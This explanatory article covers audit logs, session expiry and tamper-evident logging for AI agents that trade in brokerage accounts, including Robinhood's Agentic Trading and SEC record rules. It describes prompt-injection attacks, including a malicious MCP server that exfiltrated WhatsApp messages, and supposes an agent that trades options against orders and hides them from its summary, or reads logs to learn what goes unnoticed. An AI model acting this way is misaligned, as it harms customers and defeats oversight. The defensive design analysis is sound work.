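# Tamper-resistant audit logs and session expiry for AI agents that operate financial accounts

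## AI agents in financial accounts, audit logs and sessions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as placing orders, through software tools. In 2026, brokers began letting customers connect these agents to their investment accounts. Some brokers let agents only read balances and positions, some let them draft orders for the customer to submit, and others let them send live orders to the market without anyone checking each one.

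Audit logs and session expiry are two of the controls on AI agents that operate financial accounts. An audit log records what the agent does in the account and is stored where the agent cannot read or change it. Session expiry ends the agent's permission to act after a fixed time or after a period without requests. Both controls depend on the platform, which is the broker or exchange that holds the account and executes the orders. The company that runs the AI model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a separate party and has its own records.

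### How common the connections are

Most brokers that accept AI agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. The broker runs an MCP server with a defined list of tools that AI applications supporting the standard can call, such as fetching positions or placing an order.

Inskip's *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (2026), a November review for the commercial comparison site StockBrokers.com, reported that seven of the 14 US brokers she tests ran their own MCP server. All seven servers launched in 2026. Of the other seven brokers, four had no public programming interface, Charles Schwab and E\*TRADE had only servers built by outside developers, and eToro did not offer its agent features to US customers.

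Her list of 14 is incomplete. Tradier, a broker not on it, has an MCP server that submits stock and option orders. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors had connected agents to live accounts between January and June. Spotware, which opened its cTrader trading platform to agents, told Finance Magnates that cTrader serves more than 300 brokers and proprietary trading firms. By August, a large German bank also allowed agents to trade for customers, according to Hong (2026) in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*. These figures cover firms that offer a connection and don't measure how many customers use one. Chmiel also reported that, as of June, no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents in retail accounts and authorities were applying existing rules.

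### The path of one order

For a test order, Inskip connected Claude, Anthropic's model, to an account at Interactive Brokers and told it that she expected USO, an exchange-traded oil fund, to reach $140 within two weeks. She asked it to build a bull call spread, a trade in which the customer buys an option to purchase the fund at one price, sells an option to purchase it at a higher price, and gains if the fund rises.

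Before an agent can request anything, the customer has to grant it permission. At Interactive Brokers, she logs in on the broker's own screen and authorises one account. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* says that her login details never go to the AI platform. An authorization server, run by the broker or a separate firm, then issues an access token, a string of data that the agent presents with each request to show that it has permission. Tokens differ in what they permit. B2Broker, which supplies trading software to brokers, publishes two connections to its B2Trader platform, a read-only one with 23 tools and a full-access one with 39. B2Broker's *Connect ChatGPT* reproduces the consent screen for full access, which warns the customer that the agent will trade without asking again. If she declines, the agent gets no token.

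From there the order takes five steps.

1. **The sentence reaches the model.** The customer types into an AI application, which passes her words to the language model. The application can keep a copy of the conversation. This is where her actual wishes and the model's stated reasons appear.
2. **The model chooses a tool.** Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can pick tools on its own, from its reading of the context and the prompt. Claude fetched market data (USO stood at $127.66), compared two expiration dates and wrote a request consisting of a tool's name and the details of the trade. The standard recommends that a person be able to refuse each call, but does not require it. Any refusal here happens in the AI application, on the agent's side of the connection.
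3. **The request arrives at the broker's MCP server.** Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to send the token with every request, and requires the server to check it and reject it if it has expired. Session expiry takes effect at this point. It is also the first point at which the platform's own systems can write a record: the time, the account, the tool, the details of the order, the token behind it and the network address it came from.
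4. **The broker's order system takes over.** It applies the permissions and limits on the account. In Inskip's test the request became a draft under a separate tab, with a label showing that it came from Claude, and she could reject it or review and submit it. At other brokers the same request would be a live order.
5. **The order goes to the market.** The broker and the exchange each record the order and any trade that results.

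An agent that runs on the customer's own computer may be able to edit the files that record the first two steps, but it can't edit the records on the broker's machines. The broker's records start with the request and don't include the conversation that led to it, which stays with the customer and the AI company.

Most of the brokers in Inskip's review host their own MCP servers, but tastytrade customers have to install the server on their own machines, and Webull offers both hosted and local versions. Any log that a local server writes is on the customer's computer, where the agent may be able to reach it. The platform's record of those connections starts one step later, when the local server contacts the broker.

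MCP guarantees neither an audit log nor a token check. Authorization is optional under the standard, so the token check in step 3 exists because the broker chose to build it. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, criticises the standard for leaving audit requirements to whoever builds the server. The agency found that many builders log nothing, or only minimal operational data. It was describing MCP servers across all industries, and brokers have record-keeping duties that a weather service does not. Still, a customer cannot assume that a broker using MCP keeps a usable log.

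### Terms for records and permissions

A platform-side log is a record that the platform's own systems write when a request arrives. It differs from an agent's account of its own work, which is written by the same model that did the work. A log is append-only if people and programs can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones.

A tamper-resistant log is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident log lets someone detect an alteration afterwards. A log can have one property without the other. For example, strict access rules may keep nearly everyone out of a database, yet an administrator with the right password may still be able to rewrite a line without leaving a trace. Reconciliation compares two independently kept records of the same events to find differences, such as the broker's list of trades and the agent's summary of its day.

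Here, a session is the period during which an agent may act without a new login after the customer has authorised it. MCP had a different kind of session, which its July 2026 revision removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request is now self-contained, so a large operator can spread requests over many machines without a shared store of sessions (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

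Two kinds of timer can end a session. A fixed lifetime limits its total length, regardless of activity. An inactivity timeout ends it after a set period without use, so an agent that checks a price every minute can keep its session open indefinitely if there is no fixed lifetime. The customer or the platform can also withdraw the permission early, which is called revocation.

Many systems issue a refresh token with the access token. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent's software uses it to obtain new access tokens without a new login. Even if each access token expires within minutes, the session can continue for as long as the refresh token keeps working. This can result in standing access, which is authority that stays usable when no task needs it. Some tasks do need long permissions, such as watching a position, which may take days. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the July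 revision's guidance on refresh tokens as support for such long-running work. The authorization server still decides whether to issue a refresh token, and agents' software must not assume that it will get one.

### Four ways things go wrong

The most ordinary failure is an honest mistake, and Claude's draft for Inskip contained one. Claude found the spread at almost the same price for two expiration dates, 14 August ($2.77) and 21 August ($2.79), and chose the later one partly because it bought "an extra week of time for the same cost". For this trade, the extra week is a drawback. Inskip calculated that if the fund stood at $140 on 13 August, the spread would be worth roughly $8.30 with the earlier date and $6.30 with the later one, which reduces the profit by more than a third. A log of this order would show a valid token, a permitted account and a well-formed request. It would help the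 customer establish afterwards exactly what the agent bought and when. Session expiry cannot prevent a bad order in the first minute of a session, but it can keep an unattended agent from repeating the error for weeks.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, email or document, and the instructions cause it to act against its user. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* warns customers that, on a connection that doesn't require confirmation, a successful injection can move real money before they notice. The NSA describes a demonstration outside finance in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an AI application that also had access to WhatsApp. Hidden instructions in the server's tool descriptions caused the application to hand over the user's messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and changed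 it after the second use, so inspecting the description at installation would not have revealed the attack.

A platform-side log would record the orders that follow a prompt injection and their times, but not the injected text, which entered on the agent's side. Session expiry helps if the agent reads that text while it has no live permission to trade, but not if it reads and trades in the same session, a combination B2Broker advises customers to be cautious about.

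Someone who copies an agent's access token can bypass the agent and send requests directly to the server, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that these requests look legitimate. None of the seven trading connections that Inskip ranked lets an agent withdraw money, but a thief could still profit by making the account buy a thinly traded stock that the thief is selling. Expiry is most useful against this kind of theft, because a copied access token is worthless once it expires. The protocol therefore recommends short-lived access tokens. For applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those on a customer's own device, it also requires the authorization server to replace refresh tokens as they are used. A log is less useful for detecting the theft, because the thief's requests carry a genuine token. The best clue may be the network address,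 and the NSA wants logs to include source information where it is available. After the theft, the broker can use the log to list every order sent with that token.

The last case is an agent that disobeys its instructions and hides it. For example, an agent might buy options after the customer has forbidden options trading, then omit them from its evening summary. For a retail account, this is the most speculative of the four failures, but it is the strongest reason to keep the log away from the agent. The agent can only buy options through a request to the platform, so a complete platform-side log will record the purchase regardless of what the agent reports. It also matters that the agent can't read the log, because it might learn which actions go unnoticed.

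B2Broker makes a similar argument about notifications. Every order on its platform triggers one, so the company says an agent "cannot act silently". That holds only if the customer reads the notifications and the agent cannot interfere with them first. Many people also give an agent access to their email, where it could delete a notification. Session expiry limits how long the agent can act, and where renewal needs a fresh login, a person has to return to the account, but expiry does not make that person look at the trades.

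### Recording, expiring and blocking

An audit log shows people what an agent has done, and session expiry limits how long the agent can act. Neither mechanism checks whether an order is sensible, so a ruinous order placed during a valid session passes the token check and goes into the log.

Three other controls check orders or limit their effects. Order limits reject any order that exceeds a set value or quantity, or that is for a security not on an approved list. A separate account, such as the one Robinhood uses, limits the agent to trading with money the customer set aside for it. Human approval holds each order until a person confirms it.

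Before placing an order, tastytrade's server requires a confirmation code from a trial run of that exact order, and the code expires after 60 seconds. This stops an agent from previewing one share and then buying a thousand. But the same agent generates and uses the code, and tastytrade tells customers that it is not human approval. Human approval also has limits. The person reviewing Inskip's draft would have needed to know how option spreads gain value to spot the error about the extra week.

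These blocking controls are often optional or missing. Inskip found that Robinhood's approval setting is off by default for outside agents and that Moomoo lets the customer choose whether to require approval. Public, Inskip found, lets agents run unattended once the customer approves a strategy, and it offers no cap that the customer can set. On an account without limits or approval, a bad order can go straight to the market. The customer then depends on the log to learn of the order, and on session expiry or her own intervention to stop the agent from placing more.

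## Robinhood's agent accounts: what the broker must record and what it cannot see

Robinhood, a US broker with 27.7 million customers, opened its accounts to outside AI agents on 27 May 2026 under the name Agentic Trading. A customer connects an AI application such as Claude or ChatGPT to Robinhood's MCP server and opens a separate account for the agent to trade in. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, roughly one for every 400 customers. Most of the use was experimental. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, said some customers appeared to use the agents mainly for research, while others compared an agent's results with their own or ran several agents against each other.

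US law specifies what Robinhood must record about each order these agents send. Those rules don't cover the customer's conversation with an outside agent, although a customer who disputes a trade may need records of both the order and the conversation.

### Trading in one account, reading in all of them

The agent can place trades only in the separate Agentic account, which Robinhood (2026) presents as a safety feature. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the account numbers, positions, balances, watchlists and order history for all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. A customer who deposits $500 to try the product also shows the agent every other account she holds at Robinhood. That information goes to the AI company, whose terms then govern it. The separate account limits the trading losses a prompt injection can cause, but it doesn't stop injected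 instructions from extracting account data.

In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Seven look up information such as positions, prices and past orders. One simulates an order and returns warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an open order. None edits a past order, so the agent can read part of the broker's record but can't change it. At launch the agents could trade only shares, and Robinhood planned to add options, cryptocurrency and futures.

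Robinhood sends a push notification for each trade and shows the agent's activity in a live feed in the app. The customer can disconnect the agent with a tap. Robinhood's systems produce the feed, so the customer can check the agent's own summary against it.

The feed is less useful for checking whether the agent followed its instructions. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2% or more in a day. Weeks after giving that instruction, a customer would see a series of $100 purchases in the feed. To check them, she would have to find her original message in the AI application and compare it with the stock's price on each day.

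If the customer has told it to, an agent can trade without asking. By the end of October, Robinhood also offered its own agents in the app. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises that trade approvals for these agents are on by default, unlike those for outside agents. The app shows the activity of both kinds of agent together.

Robinhood's disclosures place the risk on the customer. The company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and it holds customers responsible for reviewing the account. This is consistent with the live activity feed, which shows the agents' orders and does not monitor the agents themselves. Robinhood records a sale because it is the broker carrying it out, whether or not the agent behind it works properly.

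LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate*, a July 2026 legal analysis, says the disclosures suggest that the customer is responsible even for the AI's legal violations, but argues that these terms do not eliminate the harder regulatory questions. The terms also don't affect the record-keeping rules, because a broker cannot use a customer contract to escape its duties to its regulator.

### What goes into an order record

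The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has two main rules on brokers' records. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them.

The online edition of the federal regulations carries the text of Rule 17a-3 as eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. For every order to buy or sell a security, the broker must write a memorandum, also known as an order ticket, that shows:

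- the terms of the order, and of any change or cancellation
- the account
- the time the broker received the order and the time it sent the order for execution
- the price at which the order executed and, where feasible, the time of execution or cancellation
- the member of the broker's staff responsible for the account, if there is one
- any other person who entered or accepted the order for the customer, or a note that the customer entered it on an electronic system
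- whether the broker or its staff used their own discretion in placing the order.

The broker must also keep a ticket for orders that never execute. Suppose an agent offers to buy a stock at a price the market doesn't reach, then cancels a minute later. The customer's holdings stay the same, but the broker still has a record of the order and its cancellation.

The ticket records when the order reached the broker, which may be long after the customer gave her instruction. If she gave the agent the standing instruction to buy after a 2% fall, it might send its first order three weeks later. The ticket would show the date of the order, with no link to her instruction.

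Besides the ticket, the broker records each trade in a daily list of all purchases and sales, in the ledger for the customer's account and in a copy of the trade confirmation. To conceal a sale completely, someone would have to change all four records consistently, on machines that the agent can't reach.

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order tickets for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Brokers must keep the daily list and the customer ledgers for six years.

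### Two ways to store the records

For many years, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use write once, read many (WORM) storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing an entry. An SEC amendment published on 3 November 2022 added a second option (Federal Register, 2022). According to the SEC, the amendment took effect on 3 January 2023 and brokers had to comply from 3 May.

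The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises most US brokers, compares the old and new requirements in *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). A broker may still use WORM storage, or it may use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can recreate the original record from it.

For example, suppose a clerk wants to change the size of a recorded sale from 200 shares to 20. WORM storage is append-only, so the clerk has to add a correction and leave the original entry as it was. With the audit-trail option, the clerk can change the entry itself, but the system has to keep the original figure and the time of the change. This makes the change detectable, provided that nobody can alter the trail.

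The audit-trail requirement does not cover every figure on a broker's screens. For example, it applies to the daily list of purchases and sales but not to each version of the information that the broker updates during the day, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). If an agent trades 40 times in one morning, the broker still needs a ticket for each order, but it may not have to keep the position figures that the agent saw between trades. Those figures could matter if the customer claims that the broker's server gave the agent a wrong number.

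The amendment also removed an early check by the regulator. Until 2023, a broker had to notify its examining authority, usually FINRA, before using an electronic record-keeping system, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*. FINRA adds that firms no longer have to state whether the system meets the required conditions. The system must automatically verify that its records are complete, but a regulator might not look at it until an examination or a dispute.

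### Orders placed by software

Rule 17a-3 does not require an order ticket to show that software placed the order. The closest required item is the identity of "any other person" who entered the order on the customer's behalf. An AI agent is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, so the more natural reading is that the customer entered the order on an electronic system. Under that reading, the ticket needs only to note the electronic entry, as it would if the customer had tapped the sell button.

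The requirement to identify people has a different origin. FINRA's 2001 *Notice to Members 01-80* says the SEC wanted to help regulators determine whether particular individuals were breaking sales rules. A name on the ticket lets an examiner find the salesperson behind a series of unsuitable trades. The SEC had no reason to ask whether the customer's own software had chosen the stock.

The item on discretion doesn't fill this gap. If a customer asks an outside agent to build a portfolio of AI suppliers, the agent chooses the stocks. But the ticket needs no discretion mark, because the mark applies only when the broker or its staff choose.

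FINRA has started to treat AI agents as a separate risk. According to the news aggregator TokenFeed's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade stocks and spend your money*, FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what users intended and make decisions that are hard to follow afterwards. The last warning applies directly to order tickets, which show a decision but not how the agent reached it. An oversight report can draw brokers' attention to this problem, but it does not change what Rule 17a-3 requires them to record.

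A broker can record more than the rule requires. Robinhood can use the access token and the separate account to identify orders from agents that connect through its MCP server. Its privacy policy has covered activity through outside AI agents since 18 August, according to *Robinhood Privacy Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The data Robinhood collects include network addresses, device identifiers and usage logs. If the AI application runs in the cloud, the network address may belong to the AI company's servers, which would help show that an order came from an agent but not who was giving the instructions.

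### Agents that use the customer's login

Identification becomes much harder when the customer gives an agent her username and password, or lets it control a browser where she is already logged in. Robinhood acknowledges that people use such methods elsewhere, and its launch announcement promotes the MCP connection as an alternative to "workarounds or unofficial APIs", meaning programming interfaces that a broker does not officially support.

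To the broker, the agent then looks like the customer. Robinhood would see a correct password and, if the agent ran on her computer, her usual device and network address. She would also lose the protection of the separate account, because the agent could trade in all of her accounts and use any other website function available to her, possibly including money transfers. If it sold the wrong shares, neither she nor the broker could easily show whether she or the agent had placed the order.

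Brokers can look for signs of automation, such as evenly timed clicks or network addresses in data centres. An agent that works slowly in the customer's own browser shows few of these signs. Strict blocking can affect people who aren't using AI agents, including customers who rely on accessibility software.

Some customers may keep sharing their login even when a broker offers a safer official connection. Robinhood's MCP connection is safer because it lets an agent manage only the money in the Agentic account. A customer who wants an agent to manage her main portfolio would have to move her money there, and she may share her login instead.

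### A disputed sale

Suppose a customer holds 200 shares of ROAR, the ticker in Robinhood's sample instructions, in her Agentic account. She tells an outside agent to sell 10% of the holding. The agent looks up her position and should then sell 20 shares, but it sends an order to sell all 200. The order executes at $50 a share, so she receives $10,000 instead of the $1,000 she expected.

The next morning ROAR trades at $55. Buying back the 180 shares she meant to keep costs $9,900, which is $900 more than she received for them. She complains to Robinhood that the agent disobeyed her.

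Robinhood's records and the conversation in the AI application answer different questions:

| Question | Robinhood's records | The conversation in the AI application |
|---|---|---|
| What sold, and from which account? | 200 shares of ROAR, from the Agentic account | The agent's report, which may be wrong |
| When, and at what price? | The times of the order and the price of $50 | The agent's report, which may be wrong |
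| Did the order come through an agent's connection? | Yes, if Robinhood keeps the connection data with the order | The application's record of the request, if it keeps one |
| What did the customer ask for? | No record from the order ticket | Her message |
| What else did the agent read? | No record of outside web pages or documents | Possibly the text, if the application keeps it |
| Why did the agent choose 200 shares? | No record from the order ticket | The agent's stated reasoning, if the application keeps it |

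The order ticket proves that the sale took place and that the order was for the whole holding, but it cannot show whether the agent made a mistake. The ticket would be the same if the customer had asked to sell everything and regretted it when the price rose, if she had changed her mind later in the conversation, or if a web page had contained hidden instructions to sell.

Other requests to Robinhood's server might narrow down the explanations. For example, if the agent simulated a sale of 20 shares and then placed an order to sell 200, that would suggest that it interpreted the instruction correctly at first and the error came later. But Rule 17a-3 covers orders and other instructions to buy or sell, and a simulation or a position lookup is probably neither. In that case, this evidence would exist only if Robinhood chose to log it.

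The law also protects the two sets of evidence differently. Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 apply to brokers, dealers and certain other securities firms, so the broker must keep its evidence of the sale for years. The rules don't cover a company that only supplies an AI model, so how long the conversation containing the instruction is kept depends largely on that company's terms and the customer's settings. If the only copy is on the customer's computer, the agent may be able to edit it, and so may the customer, who has a stake in the dispute.

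### How Robinhood might compare the instruction with the trade

Robinhood promises in its launch announcement that if a trade or payment looks wrong, support staff "can review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and see what the agent did. This applies to both Agentic Trading and a credit card for agents that Robinhood launched the same day. The announcement doesn't explain how staff would obtain the customer's request.

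The simplest solution is for the customer to send Robinhood a copy of the conversation. This would work for an honest mistake, such as the sale of 200 shares, if she still has the conversation. But a customer who regretted her own decision could leave out the message asking to sell everything, so Robinhood would need the AI company's copy to check.

The agent might also send the customer's request to Robinhood along with the order. An MCP tool can include a field for the user's request, which the model fills in when it calls the tool. Robinhood's ten tool descriptions don't mention such a field, but one could exist, because they give only each tool's purpose and not its input fields. The field would still be weak evidence, because the agent writes it. An agent that misunderstood "sell 10%" might write that the customer asked to sell her whole position. The order would then match the recorded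 request, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

For agents that Robinhood runs itself, the promise is much easier to keep. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which sets the terms for employees testing such an agent before its release, says that Robinhood logs and retains the agent's prompts, output, memory and actions. The terms for customers may differ, but Robinhood already keeps similar records for Cortex Assistant, a support tool that handles account requests. The *Cortex Agreement* says that Robinhood retains the customer's queries and commands and the assistant's responses.

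If the customer had used an agent with this kind of logging, Robinhood would have both her request to sell 10% and the order for 200 shares. Rule 17a-3 might also require it to keep her message, because the rule covers any instruction a broker receives for the sale of a security, and with an in-house agent the broker receives the customer's own words. This is only one possible reading of the rule, which predates such agents.

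In-house logging has limits too. In the employee test, the language model ran on Anthropic's systems, and according to the agreement, Robinhood did not control how Anthropic processed data there. Robinhood would also hold the main evidence in a dispute about its own product.

A conversation can be logged without anyone reading it. Under the test agreement, users should not submit complaints through the agent's chat, because the agent does not log or pass them on as complaints. A tester who typed "I never asked you to sell that" would have created a record of her objection without making a formal complaint.

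### Linking outside instructions to orders

Brokers and AI companies could preserve the same kind of evidence for outside agents. The AI application could give each customer message a reference number and attach that number to any resulting order. Robinhood would store the number with the order ticket, and the AI company would keep the message. In a dispute, staff could find the request to sell 10% without searching months of conversation.

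This only works if the application's ordinary software attaches the number, because the language model could choose the wrong one. Both companies would also need to keep their records for the same period, because a reference number is useless once the AI company has deleted the message.

Alternatively, the application could send the customer's exact words to Robinhood, which could then link them to the order from its own records without depending on the AI company's retention policy. For a standing instruction, the application would have to send the original message with every later order, along with any changes the customer had made since.

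Both approaches would cost money. The many AI applications that can connect to Robinhood would each need to support a common format, and brokers would have to store the new data and train staff to use it. The expense may be hard to justify for a customer who makes a few small trades a month, but the same system would also help customers whose agents control much larger sums.

Privacy is a more serious objection to sending the customer's words. People discuss their salaries, debts, health and families with AI applications, and a message about selling shares may explain that the customer needs the money for a divorce. A broker that stored the message for three years would hold information it didn't need to execute the order. A reference number avoids much of this problem, because the private text stays with the AI company unless there is a dispute.

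Brokers may also object to receiving customers' instructions along with their agents' orders. Robinhood currently says it does not supervise or audit outside agents. If it received the instruction "sell 10%" with an order to sell the entire holding, customers and regulators might ask why it had not stopped the trade. Automatically comparing the two could prevent some losses, but the broker would have to interpret instructions that it now leaves to customers and their agents.

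The agent's reasoning is a less reliable record than the customer's message, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match the process behind its decision. After selling all 200 shares, the agent might write that it had followed the customer's request to reduce her risk, but an investigator could not treat that explanation as proof of what caused the sale. If a broker or AI company can keep only one of the two, the customer's message is the better choice.

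Even the exact message may not settle the dispute. Suppose the customer had written "sell 10%" without mentioning a holding, and her 200 ROAR shares made up 10% of a $100,000 portfolio. She might have meant 20 shares, while the agent took her to mean 10% of the portfolio and sold all 200. A complete record would show the message and the resulting order, but someone would still have to decide which reading was reasonable.

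## Agent Flight Recorder: how alteration of a log is detected

Whoever runs the computers that hold an audit log can usually edit the log, so a customer or regulator who relies on it in a dispute needs a way to check that nobody has done so. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a logging system for AI agents that makes such edits detectable.

The Agent Flight Recorder prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. Its tests mainly used simulated agent activity, such as file edits, database queries and approval requests, and none involved trading. But the cryptography is standard, and a broker could apply it to a log of orders.

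Flight Recorder sits between an agent and its tools, on the agent's side of the connection rather than the platform's. The design assumes that an attacker may take over the machine that runs the agent and also reach the log. The problem is then what the log can still prove. A broker has the same problem if one of its own administrators wants to change a record.

### The fields in each entry

For each action the agent takes, Flight Recorder writes one entry with eight fields:

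- the action that the model proposed, including the tool and its inputs
- the automatic checks that ran on the proposal, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the person's identity, the time and the prompt they saw
- the command that the software actually ran
- the result, such as a reply or an error
- the sources the agent had read, and whether it was working in a test or a live system
- the versions of the agent and its tools
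- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one, and the authority it passed on.

For the disputed sale of 200 ROAR shares, the log would show that the agent proposed to sell 200 and that an order for 200 went out. It would also identify any web page the agent retrieved, which would help an investigator looking for hidden instructions. But the log has no separate field for the customer's message, "sell 10%". The designers also left out the model's reasoning on purpose, because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and AI companies' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

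Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the relevant field in Flight Recorder returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote the test questions themselves. They also compared their system with a very basic log, and a commercial logging product would probably do better than the text search.

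### A chain of hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a programmer's introduction to the subject, states that in practice nobody can find two different messages with the same hash, which is the property that matters most for logs. Working backwards from a hash to an unknown message is also infeasible, unless the message is easy to guess.

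Flight Recorder uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash whether the message is one order or a year of orders. Changing a single digit of the message produces an unrelated hash, so software must write each entry in exactly one format before hashing it. Otherwise, recording the same quantity as "10" once and "10.0" later would look like tampering.

A hash chain links each entry in a log to all the entries before it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another logging system for agents, the method goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. The rule for each new hash is:

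h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i−1) is the previous hash, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The software combines the previous hash with the new entry and hashes the result.

This example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of shares in the new order, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 000. The table shows the hashes for five orders before and after someone changes the third order from "sell 10" to "sell 100".

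| Entry | Order | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 200 ROAR | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | Buy 20 ROAR | 420 | 420 |
| 3 | Sell 10 ROAR, changed to sell 100 | 950 | 040 |
| 4 | Buy 30 ROAR | 680 | 310 |
| 5 | Sell 40 ROAR | 800 | 210 |

For entry 3, the original calculation is 7 × 420 + 10 = 2,950, which gives 950. After the change, it is 7 × 420 + 100 = 3,040, which gives 040. The new value changes the hashes of entries 4 and 5, although nobody edited those orders.

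Suppose the editor changes the order but not the stored hashes. Anyone who recalculates the third hash gets 040 but finds 950 in the log. If the editor also replaces the third hash with 040, the mismatch moves to the fourth entry. To hide the change, the editor has to replace every hash from the third entry to the end.

Anyone who controls the whole log can easily alter it and rebuild the hash chain so that it passes every internal check. SHA-256 is public and requires no secret, so the editor can run the same software that produced the original chain. Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds to process an event, and at that speed someone could rebuild a log of a million events in under a minute.

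*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, and says that the system's log has this limit too. The software recalculates the chain and reports the first break, but it can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere.

### Anchoring the latest hash

Anchoring means giving the latest hash to an outside party that the log's operator does not control. In the example, the platform sends the fifth hash, 800, to an auditor after the fifth order. If someone later rewrites the third order and rebuilds the chain, the fifth hash becomes 210. The auditor compares the two values and knows that at least one of the first five entries has changed.

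The auditor doesn't need to see any orders and has to store only 32 bytes for each anchor. However, the auditor can't tell from a mismatch which entry changed or what it originally contained. Recovering the original order requires another copy of the log.

The outside party is essential. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for preserving evidence of what agents do, points out that if a log stays within the operator's own systems, everyone else still has to trust the operator. A broker gains little protection by sending each hash to another department if the same administrator can edit both copies.

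Anchoring protects only the entries that existed when the operator sent the hash, so a platform that anchors its log every ten minutes leaves up to ten minutes of entries open to rewriting. Suppose it anchors at 10:00 and 10:10, and an intruder takes control at 10:09. The intruder cannot change anything from before 10:00 without creating a mismatch, but they can rewrite the entries from the nine minutes since then and rebuild that part of the chain. The 10:10 anchor will then be made from the false version.

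More frequent anchors shorten this period but cost more. Flight Recorder publishes its anchors on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the price for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

| Events between anchors | Period open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
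| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A layer-2 network processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in batches. At the same prices, anchoring every ten minutes for a year would cost about $120 on a layer-2 network and about $360,000 on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network but assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

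Anchors also have to arrive on schedule. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps acting and the unprotected period grows. A dishonest operator could delay an anchor to gain time to edit the log, so an outside party has to notice when one is late.

### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A hash chain is a slow way to check one order in a large log. If a customer wants to confirm that the log still contains her sale from January, and the latest anchor is from December, she has to recalculate the chain through every later entry, including those of other customers.

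A Merkle tree reduces this work. Ralph Merkle introduced the structure in his 1979 doctoral thesis. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This last hash is the root. For eight orders, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
        H(1-4)                H(5-8)
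       /      \              /      \
   H(1-2)    H(3-4)      H(5-6)    H(7-8)
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   1    2    3    4      5    6    7    8
```

If anyone changes order 3, its hash changes, and so do H(3-4), H(1-4) and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For order 3, the platform gives the customer the order and three hashes: the hash of order 4, H(1-2) and H(5-8). She hashes order 3 and combines the result with the hash of order 4 to get H(3-4). She combines that with H(1-2) to get H(1-4), and then with H(5-8) to get the root. If her result matches the root that the outside party holds, order 3 is in the log unchanged. She needs to get the root from the outside party, because a platform that had rewritten the log could give her the root of the rewritten log.

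Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of one million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in an agent logging system that held 10,000 entries.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed the original version of this tree for growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was present could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain and took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

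They also gave the tree a second proof, which shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(1-4), when the log contained only the first four orders. After four more orders, the platform gives the auditor the new root and H(5-8). The auditor hashes H(1-4) and H(5-8) together. If the result matches the new root, the log still begins with the same four orders in the same sequence. Other log sizes require more hashes, but the proof for a million entries needs no more than about 40.

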